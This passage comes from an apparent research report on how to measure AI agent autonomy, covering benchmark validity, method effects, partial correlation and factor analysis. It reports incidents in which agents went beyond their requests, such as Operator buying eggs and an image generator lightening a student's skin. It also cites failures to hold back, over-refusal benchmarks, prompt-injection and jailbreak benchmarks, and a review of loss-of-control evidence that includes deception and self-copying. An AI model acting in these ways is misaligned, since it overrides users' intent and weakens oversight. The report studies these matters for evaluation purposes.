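Desai and colleagues did by far the largest study of this kind on AI tests. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept it was supposed to measure. Seventeen benchmarks covered four capability concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, and 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal. They dropped four benchmarks on which the top and middle models scored almost the same and four on which answer formatting distorted the rankings, then compared the model rankings on the other 48.

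The safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. Correlations between benchmarks for the same concept, whether refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, varied widely and were often near or below zero. A company could therefore score well on one bias benchmark and badly on another, even if both scores were calculated correctly.

Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Except for summarisation, benchmarks with the same label agreed consistently, but they often agreed just as well with benchmarks with a different label. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, for instance, ranked the models in much the same order, so they gave little evidence of measuring two separate abilities.

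Desai and colleagues also looked at individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the item response model from earlier in the report in two ways, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then compared how well each version predicted answers that they had held back. Their measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen failure. Separate abilities raised AUC by this much on average:

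| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two capability benchmarks, same concept | 0.012 |
| Two safety benchmarks, same concept | 0.032 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One reasoning and one knowledge benchmark | 0.011 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| One refusal and one over-refusal benchmark | 0.062 |

A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do not require more distinct abilities than two reasoning benchmarks do. Refusal and over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests, separate much more clearly. Researchers designed over-refusal benchmarks to catch a failure that refusal benchmarks miss, and models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. This suggests that benchmarks can separate two concepts when they are designed around a precise difference, which is encouraging for telling human relationship apart from decision sophistication.

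Some benchmarks are probably mislabeled. BBQ, for example, is supposed to measure bias, with questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Similarly, a test of whether an agent asks for help at the right moment might mostly measure whether it understood the task.

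### Score format as a method effect

How a test is scored can matter more than what it is meant to measure, which is the most worrying result for anyone comparing autonomy scores. Desai and colleagues took the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and tried to predict the correlation between each pair from whether the two were meant to measure the same concept and whether they used the same score format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched exactly against a key, and free answers scored by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they grouped the formats into just two categories, scored by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept was slightly negative.

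They found a similar pattern within bias. Scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for gender bias from two different benchmarks, which fails Campbell and Fiske's third criterion.

These results all come from benchmarks in which a model answers a single prompt. Desai and colleagues left out tasks with several turns to limit computation, so they tested no agents, and their data don't reflect tools, scaffolds or approval rules. The coefficients can't be used to estimate the size of method effects in autonomy scores, but they make it unsafe to assume that those effects are small.

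Agent tests have more design features that could act as methods. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classified 40 agent-safety benchmarks on six such features, including how realistic the environment is, which tools the agent gets and how the agent is scored. For scoring, 28 benchmarks used fixed rules, seven used language models, four combined scoring methods, and one used rubrics written by people. The paper also found that more realistic environments consistently produced higher rates of unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones testing similar risks.

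These features tend to vary together. By the paper's classification, AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether incentives push an agent to break rules, differ on all six features. If they rank agents differently, nobody can tell which feature is responsible, or whether the two benchmarks measure different behaviour. Researchers can avoid this by changing one feature at a time. With autonomy, they could have a fixed rule, a language model and a group of people each score all three dimensions on the same set of saved agent runs. This would show how much of the agreement depends on the scorer. The methods still wouldn't be fully independent, because all the scorers would be using the same runs.

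### When weak agreement is not a bad sign

Low correlations don't always mean a measure is bad. Desai and colleagues note in discussing their own results that safety can depend on the task, the user, the environment and the standard applied, so two good safety benchmarks may reasonably disagree. The same could be true of autonomy. Automatic approvals and interruptions both rise among experienced Claude Code users, so two sound measures of human relationship can support opposite conclusions about autonomy. A formative model wouldn't require them to agree.

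This is a fair defence of the oversight attributes in the AutoGen ratings. Consulting users, keeping an agent's steps in a fixed order and providing a dashboard are different ways to control an agent, and a developer can choose any combination. But then "oversight" covers three separate things, and a high score on one does little to predict the other two.

But the defence only works for measures of different parts of a property, because two measures of the same part should agree however complex the whole is. Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a test of whether models comply with harmful requests when someone tries to trick them, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. Both score harmful compliance, whereas AgentHarm and R-Judge have little in common except that both are described as measuring "safety". The sample was only 19 models, with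 an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, but the contrast is what one would expect if "safety" covers several properties that good tests can measure separately.

For autonomy, this is a reason to build the matrix from narrow indicators, such as how often an agent needs approval, rather than from whole dimensions. If measures of approval from the code and from the logs correlate at only 0.3, the complexity of autonomy can't explain the low correlation, but noise might. If both measures had reliabilities of 0.4, a correlation of 0.3 would imply a true correlation of 0.75 (0.3/√(0.4 × 0.4)), and the remedy would be more data on each agent. If the reliabilities were 0.9 and 0.8, the implied true correlation would be only 0.35, so the two would be measuring different things.

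Campbell and Fiske list three explanations for such a result: neither method measures the trait well, one of them measures something else, or the trait isn't a single thing. With code and logs the third is quite likely, because code mostly reflects permission and logs reflect behaviour. The data-repair agent that had permission for 60 repairs but made only 40 would look different in each, and both records would be right. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, argue that researchers should often study the method in its own right instead of treating it as a source of error. Here that would mean reporting permission and behaviour as two scores and treating the gap between them as a finding.

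Marsh and colleagues also recommend using several indicators for every combination of trait and method, replacing raw correlations with estimates that correct for measurement error, and testing each criterion statistically. They demonstrate this on a sample of 18,047, but autonomy researchers are unlikely to have nearly that many independent agents. Models that fit separate trait and method factors simultaneously often fail to produce usable estimates, even on simulated data built to suit them. Campbell and Fiske's simpler comparisons are more realistic for now, but they also need a reasonably large sample. With 100 independent agents, a correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.63. That would show that two methods of measuring the same dimension agree to some extent, but it often wouldn't show that they agree more than different dimensions correlate within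 one method.

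## Testing whether autonomy is distinct from capability

Several measures of autonomy could agree with each other because they all measure capability. People give longer tasks and more freedom to agents that do good work, so the length of an agent's turns and the share of its actions that go ahead without approval partly reflect its capability. In Zheng and colleagues' two-ladder scheme, an agent's capability level explicitly caps its permission level.

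Many supposed measures of autonomy are actually success rates. Lassiter and Bent point out that the nine benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a widely used system for comparing agents, measure specific capabilities such as competitive programming. The leaderboard doesn't directly measure autonomy or the other properties that make a system an agent.

### Changing permission and capability separately

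A researcher can change AutoGen's setting for human input without changing the model, which allows a fairly clean experiment. The researcher first runs one model on the same tasks with the setting at "always", "terminate" (consult the user only about when to stop) and "never", then keeps the setting constant and switches to a stronger model. A measure of permission should change only with the setting, and a measure of capability should change only with the model.

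Suppose the results were as follows, with "terminate" somewhere in between:

| Indicator | Weaker model, "always" | Weaker model, "never" | Stronger model, "always" | Stronger model, "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps taken without consulting the user | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Tasks completed | 40% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Human raters' autonomy score (1 to 5) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The setting largely determines the top row. The raters' scores rise by 0.5 when the agent stops consulting anyone and by 1.5 when the model improves, so the raters are mostly scoring capability.

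The researcher has to turn off any automatic reply that would let an agent set to "always" continue on its own. The user should approve everything and offer no hints, because otherwise the "always" setting would give the agent help as well as less permission. Two models can also differ in more than capability. For example, the stronger one may have had more training in when to ask, so it would be better to compare several models from different developers.

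An agent's success can depend heavily on help from the user. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that may fail a set number of times before it asks a person for help. When the agent had to craft a stone pickaxe, raising the limit from one failure to three cut human participation from nearly 30% to 10%, but success fell sharply at any limit above three. On the easier task of crafting a wooden sword, the agent always succeeded with limits of up to five. A researcher who used only the harder task might conclude that less human involvement means less capability.

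Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, come closest to the permission half of the experiment. They ran OpenAI's o3-mini model under a rule that a person must approve every consequential action, and again under a rule requiring approval only for those that an automatic security check couldn't clear. The average number of approvals over five runs of the test suite fell from 48.2 to 32.4, while task completion stayed the same. No people took part in the runs, so Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed that the user would say yes.

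Another proposed measure, TCR@k, is the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k approvals per task. With unlimited approvals it measures capability, and with k = 0 it measures what the agent completes without approval. But TCR@0 still depends partly on capability, because an agent can't complete a task alone if it can't complete it at all. Suppose one agent completes 80% of tasks with unlimited approvals and 40% with none, while another completes 50% and 40%. They tie on TCR@0, although the weaker agent does four-fifths of its successful tasks without approval and the stronger one does only half.

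The raw number of approvals is also misleading because Kolluri and colleagues count approvals only on completed tasks. An agent can have a higher count simply because it completes more tasks. Comparing 48.2 with 32.4 is still fair because the completion rates were equal.

Researchers have varied permission in similar ways in user studies. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent that writes messages and either always needs approval to send them, needs it only when a message may contain sensitive information, or never needs it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), every participant supervised the same simulated day of agent actions. The only difference was whether the user approved each action, a model screened the actions first, or the user wrote standing rules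 in advance. Either design would suit a test of autonomy scores if raters replaced the users.

### Restraint and capability across models

The best evidence for the other half of the experiment, in which the model changes, is about whether agents stop when they should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair consists of a task that is fine to carry out and a version with a single change that makes it wrong to proceed. In one example, the agent has to confirm that a draft law is the approved 2024 version and write a briefing from it, but a registry lists the approved version as 2025.

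On average, agents correctly carried out 80.6% of the tasks that were fine and correctly held back on 59.1% of those that weren't. Good performance on one didn't guarantee good performance on the other:

| Models | Correctly acted | Correctly held back |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| Open-weight models | 81.2% | 53.1% |
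| Closed models | 79.6% | 62.4% |

Within each model, passing one version of a task was almost unrelated to passing the other, with an average correlation of −0.10. As a simple control for capability, Liu and colleagues also restricted the analysis to pairs where the model had carried out the legitimate version correctly. The median model still failed to hold back on 41% of the matching tasks.

This is decent evidence that restraint is partly separate from the ability to complete tasks. But the −0.10 correlation is across tasks within a model, so it doesn't show whether better models are more restrained. An agent inclined to go ahead with certain tasks would also tend to pass the version where it should go ahead and fail the one where it should hold back, which lowers the correlation. Spotting a conflict in a registry also takes skill, so a low score for holding back could mean that the agent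 is too independent or that it didn't notice the problem.

### Partial correlation

Researchers often can't rerun other people's products under new settings, so they have to control for capability statistically. Partial correlation estimates how closely two indicators would correlate among agents of equal capability:

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz)r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

Here x and y are two indicators of autonomy, and z is capability. If the indicators correlate at 0.60 with each other and at 0.70 with capability, the partial correlation is (0.60 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.22. Capability therefore accounts for most of the correlation that seemed to reflect autonomy. The estimate would also be imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.40 for 100 independent agents and −0.26 to 0.61 for 20.

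Even the partial correlation of 0.22 may be too high, because the formula assumes the capability score has no measurement error. If that score has a reliability of 0.8, each indicator's true correlation with capability is 0.70/√0.8, or 0.78. The partial correlation then falls to about −0.03, so the indicators share almost nothing beyond capability.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Both rise on hot days, and over 120 days they correlate at 0.49. The correlation falls to 0.33 after controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of only 0.40, and to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature.

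Collecting more data makes this worse, because a leftover correlation caused by measurement error is more likely to be statistically significant in a larger sample. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios, with 3,000 cases and reliabilities of 0.4, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 48% of the time. Reliabilities of 0.8 reduce that to 16%, which is still too high. They recommend structural equation models, which can allow for measurement error in the capability score.

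### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Wang, Han and colleagues used partial correlation in their July 2026 audit of four agent-safety benchmarks: R-Judge, AgentHarm, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. The last two test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. The audit covered up to 22 endpoints (particular versions of models, reached over the internet) and controlled for a combined score on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. None of the four benchmarks measures autonomy, but the audit shows what is involved in testing whether autonomy is distinct from capability.

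The knowledge score correlated at 0.60 with success on a set of customer service tasks. After controlling for the knowledge score, the audit found no significant correlation between success on those tasks and R-Judge, InjecAgent or AgentHarm. It left out AgentDojo because only five endpoints had results. The largest partial correlation was the 0.72 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97) already mentioned, between AgentHarm and safety under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

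The 0.72 is encouraging, but two tests of harmful compliance should agree anyway, and there are other reasons to be cautious:

- Knowledge correlated at only 0.08 with jailbreak safety, which left little shared dependence on knowledge to remove.
- AgentHarm treats a failed attempt to do harm as safe, so an incompetent agent can look well behaved.
- Two models couldn't complete AgentHarm's tool-based tasks. If both would have scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would include zero.
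- MMLU and GPQA don't test planning or the use of tools, so the audit controlled for only part of capability.

The non-significant results also do not show that safety is distinct from task success, because the study was likely to detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more and ran each model once per benchmark.

The correlation with capability also depended on the scoring rule. MMLU correlated at 0.71 with R-Judge scores that gave equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe runs, but at only 0.16 with scores calculated from the same answers using safe runs alone. Autonomy researchers should therefore choose their scoring rule before they look at its correlation with capability. Otherwise, they could pick whichever rule makes autonomy look most distinct.

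### Predicting agent scores from ordinary questions

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tested how well cheap questions that involve no agent can predict scores on expensive agent benchmarks. For each benchmark, they selected 100 questions from a pool of nearly 60,000. They used 13 models to choose the questions and fit a prediction formula, applied it to a fourteenth model, and repeated this until they had predicted every model's score:

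| Agent benchmark | Average error, in percentage points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research with web browsing and other tools) | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software issues) | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (the same, with images) | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing software tests) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

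The selected questions didn't have to resemble the tasks. Of the 100 questions selected for SWE-bench Verified, 65 involved images, although the benchmark's tasks are text-only. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separated the strongest models well, whereas most models could already handle the coding questions. We would also expect this result if a general factor lay behind many different capability tests.

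An autonomy score based on task success would probably be just as predictable, in which case it would add little to an inexpensive capability test. This may not hold for other autonomy scores, because Song and colleagues ran every model in the same scaffold, so differences in approval rules couldn't affect the results. The sample of fourteen models is also small, and the predictions may be worse for a new kind of model.

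The same method could test an autonomy score. If ordinary questions predict the score about as well as its reliability allows, it probably measures capability. If they predict an agent's task success but not its autonomy score, that is evidence that the score measures something other than capability. This holds only if the autonomy score is reliable, because nothing would predict a score that was mostly noise.

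### Predicting interventions, unauthorised actions and harm

In practice, a regulator needs to know whether an autonomy score helps predict trouble once capability is known, a property called incremental validity. To test for it, a researcher predicts an outcome from capability alone, adds the autonomy score, and checks how much the predictions improve for new agents.

Suppose harm correlates at 0.50 with capability and 0.45 with autonomy, and the two correlate at 0.70 with each other. Capability alone explains 25% of the variation in harm and autonomy alone explains 20%, but together they explain only 27%. Even the two percentage points that autonomy adds could come from error in the capability score, because autonomy correlates with capability and can therefore pick up some of the effect of capability that the score misses.

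Finding a good outcome to predict is harder than doing this calculation. Many autonomy scores already count human interventions, which are the obvious choice. If an agent gets a low score because people often interrupt it, the score will "predict" interruptions. Scoring autonomy from the code and counting interventions in later logs would avoid some of this circularity.

Unauthorised actions can be too rare to study without very large samples. In one experiment in *DelegationBench* (2026), models received a task and a policy stating what needed approval. They acted without required approval in 2 of 600 cases, and at that rate it would take about 15,000 cases to observe 50 violations. In 268 valid tests where the user denied an action, the models never took it. Failures were more common in Liu and colleagues' tasks, where agents neither held back nor refused in 19.7% of the runs where they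 should have. But those agents often had to spot the problem themselves, so their failures may be mistakes rather than disregard for permission.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 reported incidents by how involved people were when something went wrong. It put 453 at low autonomy and 242 at high autonomy, and two coders agreed almost perfectly on a sample (a kappa of 0.95). All 12 of its failure types occurred at both levels, though often in different forms. For example, two systems went beyond what the user had requested: an image generator lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot, and OpenAI's Operator spent a journalist's money on a dozen eggs when asked only to find cheap ones.

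These counts can't show whether greater autonomy leads to more harm, because nobody knows how much use each group of agents gets. If high-autonomy agents accounted for 10% of use, their incident rate would be nearly five times that of the other agents, but if they accounted for half, it would be only about half the others' rate. A test of incremental validity would also need a capability score for each agent, including the many that had no incident.

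Evidence about the most serious outcomes is weaker still. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) evaluated 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to developers losing control of an AI system, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. None got the top rating for external validity, the extent to which a study's results carry over to real use.

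Their evidence on agency, which includes autonomy, came from three studies, two of which were METR's work on task completion. They were therefore measuring agency partly by capability, which was supposed to be separate from it. Uuk and colleagues raise a similar concern about situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, because scores on one test of it correlated moderately with MMLU scores.

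They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which rates the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the outcome. They assessed models released up to mid-2025, so the rating is little evidence of what current models can do. But it does mean that an autonomy score could fail to predict one of these outcomes because the outcome measure is flawed.

### What a strong correlation can't settle

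A correlation of 0.9 between autonomy and capability would not by itself show that they are the same thing. If a company drops an agent's approval requirements only after the agent passes a hard capability test, permission and capability will correlate strongly across its products, yet the company could still change any agent's permission without changing its capability. The correlation could be just as strong if a rater scored autonomy by counting the tasks an agent completes, but in that case it would be because both scores measure capability.

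Statistical controls can't distinguish these cases. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* explains that the correlations can be identical whether a third variable causes both of the others, lies on the causal path between them, or merely correlates with one of them. The same statistical test applies in all three situations.

Researchers can use the AutoGen experiment to separate autonomy from capability. When they change the setting from "always" to "never", the company's permission score changes but the rater's task count doesn't, if the user was only approving actions and not helping. Decision sophistication is harder to test because no single setting controls it, but researchers could give the same agent instructions with and without a plan. If the agent's score rose with a better model but never when it had to make its own plan,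 it would be hard to defend the score as a measure of who does the planning.

Autonomy could pass this test and still be of little use for choosing which products to inspect. If every product combined a strong model with loose approval rules, a regulator using a capability score would choose much the same products. A separate autonomy score would matter more once the regulator had found a problem, because a company can tighten an approval rule more easily than it can make a model less capable.

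## Finding how many factors the scores contain

A profile of three autonomy scores is worth reporting only if agents differ in about three ways. Researchers can use exploratory factor analysis to look for structure in the correlations between scores, or confirmatory factor analysis to test a structure they chose in advance.

Suppose they have nine indicators, three for each dimension, and have already dealt with method effects. They might find any of these structures:

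| Structure | Expected correlations | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | Positive throughout, and no higher within a dimension than between dimensions | One score |
| Three correlated factors | Positive throughout, but higher within a dimension | A profile |
| A general factor plus three specific ones | Much the same as for three correlated factors | An overall score plus a profile |
| No common factor | Near zero, or too irregular for a few factors to reproduce | Each indicator separately, or a formative index |

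### From correlations to factors

An exploratory analysis goes roughly like this:

1. Calculate the correlation between every pair of indicators.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance of one weighted combination of the indicators. The first combination captures as much variance as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. With nine indicators, the eigenvalues add up to nine.
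3. Decide how many factors to keep. The Kaiser rule keeps those with eigenvalues above 1, which is the variance of a single indicator. In parallel analysis, the researcher generates many tables of random numbers the same size as the real one, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue beats 95% of the random ones in the same position.
4. Estimate each indicator's loading on each factor.
5. Rotate the factors. Many sets of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well, so researchers choose one that is easy to interpret, usually with each indicator loading heavily on one factor. An oblique rotation lets the factors correlate, as dimensions of autonomy probably would.
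6. Check how well the loadings reproduce the correlations, and work out what the factors mean.

Two invented datasets show how much depends on the third step. Both contain three dimensions with three indicators each, but the dimensions are more closely related in dataset B:

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation within a dimension | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Correlation between dimensions' indicators | 0.2 | 0.5 |
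| Correlation between the dimensions themselves | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Eigenvalues | 3.4, 1.6, 1.6, then six of 0.4 | 5.2, 0.7, 0.7, then six of 0.4 |
| Factors kept by the Kaiser rule | 3 | 1 |

Parallel analysis would also keep only one factor in dataset B, however many agents the researcher tested. The random eigenvalues approach 1 as the sample grows, and 0.7 is still below that. Another version of parallel analysis first removes the variance unique to each indicator. The eigenvalues in dataset B are then 4.8, 0.3 and 0.3, and the random values they must exceed shrink towards zero as the sample grows, so a large enough sample would reveal all three factors. A report that an analysis "retained one factor" may therefore mean only that the dimensions are closely related.

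Even then, the data couldn't show whether dataset B has three correlated factors or a general factor plus specific ones. Three factors that correlate at 0.83, with loadings of 0.77, give exactly the correlations in the table. A general factor with loadings of 0.71 and three uncorrelated specific factors with loadings of 0.32 give the same correlations. Choosing between the two models would require information beyond the correlations, such as results from an experiment that changed only one dimension.

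### Testing a structure chosen in advance

In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher specifies beforehand which indicators belong to which factor and fixes the other loadings at zero. Software then estimates the remaining numbers, and the researcher compares the correlations the model implies with the observed ones. The standardised root mean squared residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between the two sets. Kearns reports that, by convention, an SRMR of up to 0.10 is acceptable and up to 0.06 is excellent.

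Those conventions would miss the three dimensions in dataset B. A single factor with equal loadings implies a correlation of 0.525 between every pair of indicators, which differs from the real correlations by only 0.075 within dimensions and 0.025 between them. The model's SRMR is therefore about 0.04, which counts as excellent. In dataset A, the same model has an SRMR of about 0.15 and clearly fails.

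Rival models can also fit about equally well. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six structures on answers from more than 4,000 models to questions from six benchmarks. They measured fit with RMSEA, another index of misfit for which lower is better, and also tested how well each structure predicted answers they had held back:

| Structure | RMSEA | AUC on held-out answers |
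|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six factors that all depend on a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus six specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, with the specific factors correlated | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The structure that fitted best was among the worst at prediction, probably because it was flexible enough to fit chance patterns in the data. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, flexible models could still fit well. Good prediction wasn't enough either, since six unrelated factors predicted as well as any other structure but fitted the correlations worst. Hardy and colleagues preferred a general factor plus specific ones, which fitted and predicted well.

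These are capability benchmarks, but the same check would work for an autonomy scale. If shuffling the indicators among task scope, human relationship and decision sophistication barely changes how well a three-factor model fits, the model's good fit is no evidence for those dimensions.

### How a general factor appears

When p tests all correlate with each other at r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (p − 1)r and each of the others is 1 − r. For twelve tests that all correlate at 0.79, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 11 × 0.79, or about 9.7, which is 81% of the total variance. The other eleven are 0.21 each.

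Zhu found almost exactly this. The twelve benchmarks behind the mean rank correlation of 0.79, cited at the start of this report, had a first eigenvalue of 9.53, or 79.4% of the variance. That percentage adds little to the average correlation and doesn't show why the benchmarks correlate. Models could have one underlying ability, or several that improve together because developers keep adding data and computing power.

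Zhu took the scores from a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests every model in the same way. Four of the twelve benchmarks were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid work or multi-step tasks with tools:

- **GDPval** has judges compare models' work on professional tasks.
- **Terminal-Bench v2.1** has agents complete tasks through a command line.
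- **τ²-Bench** and **τ³-Banking** have agents use tools to help simulated customers.

The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, reasoning over long documents and following instructions. Zhu wanted to know whether the economic benchmarks measure something the others don't, and set the hypotheses and pass marks before collecting the data.

Zhu used parallel analysis and retained one factor, because the second eigenvalue was 0.91, well below the 1.57 that random data could produce. By this test, the four economic benchmarks don't form a factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, after adjusting for release date, all four loaded most heavily on the same one. But a test of broad knowledge and a set of hard coding tasks also loaded most heavily on that factor, and the three factors were strongly correlated.

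None of this tests the dimensions of autonomy, because every score in the analysis measures how well a model did, and none separately measures how much a person had to approve or who made the plan. The τ-Bench tests come closest, because an agent passes only if it gets the confirmations that the customer's company requires. But an agent that skips a confirmation gets the same failing score as one that changes the wrong record.

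As Zhu recounts, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors across 29 language models and 27 tasks. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on twelve tests, found a mean correlation of 0.73, and extracted a general factor that correlated at about 0.6 with model size. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis again supported one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. The scores, like Zhu's, came from Artificial Analysis, so this is not really independent confirmation of Zhu's result.

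The pattern also appears outside tests of knowledge and reasoning. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) found one factor that explained 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' scores on six kinds of creative work, such as humour and storytelling. They had first averaged 67 datasets into those six scores, which tends to raise correlations. If datasets correlate at 0.5 within a kind of work and 0.4 between kinds, the average of ten datasets of one kind correlates at about 0.73 with the average of ten of another. Averaging many indicators into three autonomy scores would similarly make the dimensions look more alike than the individual indicators do.

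### How one factor can lose to several

Zhu's second test had the opposite result. It predicted models' scores on each economic benchmark from their scores on the other eleven. A linear method that used the plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in economic scores, while one that used three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but unlikely to be chance. The average squared error fell by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. Using two, four or five factors also gave better predictions than using the average.

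These results are compatible because the tests have very different standards. To be retained, a second factor needed an eigenvalue above 1.57, which is 13% of the total variance. To improve a prediction, it only had to add some useful information. Suppose two models have the same average score, but one is better at using tools and the other at exam questions. Their average scores would give both the same predicted GDPval score, but a second factor could distinguish them, even if most models differ mainly in overall ability.

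Zhu also attributes the disagreement partly to the sample, which was small for the structural test but large enough for the predictive one. Sample size can't fully explain it, because a larger sample would have lowered the threshold from 1.57 towards 1, and an eigenvalue of 0.91 would still have fallen below it.

The prediction result doesn't show that economic benchmarks measure a separate ability, either. The predictors for each economic benchmark always included the other three, and using three factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks about as much. The improvement also depended on the method. With random forests and gradient boosting, which build predictions from decision trees, three factors predicted all four economic benchmarks less accurately than the plain average did. The linear result is more convincing, because the tree-based methods were less accurate overall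 and 96 configurations are not many for them. But the factors themselves were questionable. The first factor alone explained only 11% of the variation in economic scores, far less than the plain average, so it was clearly not the same as overall ability.

It would be sensible to run both kinds of test for autonomy, because even if we find one factor, the three dimension scores might still predict interventions better than their total does.

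### Removing size and release date

A general factor could arise simply because newer models are better at everything. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's first factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then used regression to remove the effect of date from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. In the three-factor version, the first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This 14.9-point drop was just short of the 15 points Zhu had specified in advance, and its 95% interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. Parallel analysis still retained one factor.

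Kearns similarly removed the effect of model size from the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. This lowered the mean correlation between groups from 0.64 to 0.48 and the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34. Parallel analysis then supported six factors instead of five. Size therefore explains a good part of the general factor, but far from all of it.

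Converting the scores to a logit scale, rather than controlling for size, split the dominant factor in Kearns's analysis. The logit scale stretches out differences near the top and bottom. In the simplest model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the groups shared. In the full model, which included both the conversion and the control for size, the largest factor accounted for only 41%. With the conversion alone, the three largest factors already accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Zhu initially misread this result and set the 15-point threshold partly on that basis, then reported the mistake but kept the threshold.

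An autonomy researcher could remove the effect of release date or size in the same way, but would have to consider what else this would remove. If developers loosen approval rules as their models get better, adjusting for date would also remove part of a real change in permission. Comparing products released at about the same time would avoid some of this problem but leave a smaller sample.

### Why the number of factors changes

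Different methods can give different numbers of factors for the same data. On Zhu's twelve benchmarks, parallel analysis and the Kaiser rule both gave one factor. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards better fit and penalises extra parameters, gave four. Zhu also cites Maimon and colleagues (2026), who found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks using the Kaiser rule and a threshold for total variance. With 44 benchmarks, the Kaiser rule will keep a factor that explains just over 2% of the variance.

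The choice of models also affects how many factors a study finds, because tests correlate more strongly across models with a wide range of ability. If two tests correlate at 0.79 across all models, and a researcher selects only models with similar scores on one of them, so that those scores vary 30% as much as before, the correlation falls to about 0.36. This may be part of why *APTBench* (2025) found weak and mostly negative correlations between general benchmarks and agent benchmarks, while Zhu found strong positive ones. A study of leading commercial agents could likewise find several factors where a study that included old and weak agents would find one.

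The choice of tests also affects how many factors appear. Haznitrama and colleagues added new tests adapted from human neuropsychology to see what the standard benchmarks had missed. Scores on picture puzzles, in which the model has to infer a visual pattern, correlated at only 0.09 with the average of the standard benchmarks. That figure is very imprecise because it comes from just ten models, but it illustrates how a set of similar tests can produce one factor simply because it leaves out other kinds.

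Measures of behaviour seem less likely to form one factor than measures of capability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Three factors explained 77% and fitted much better:

- **Refusal strictness** covered three tests of refusing harmful requests, with a test of answering harmless ones at the opposite end.
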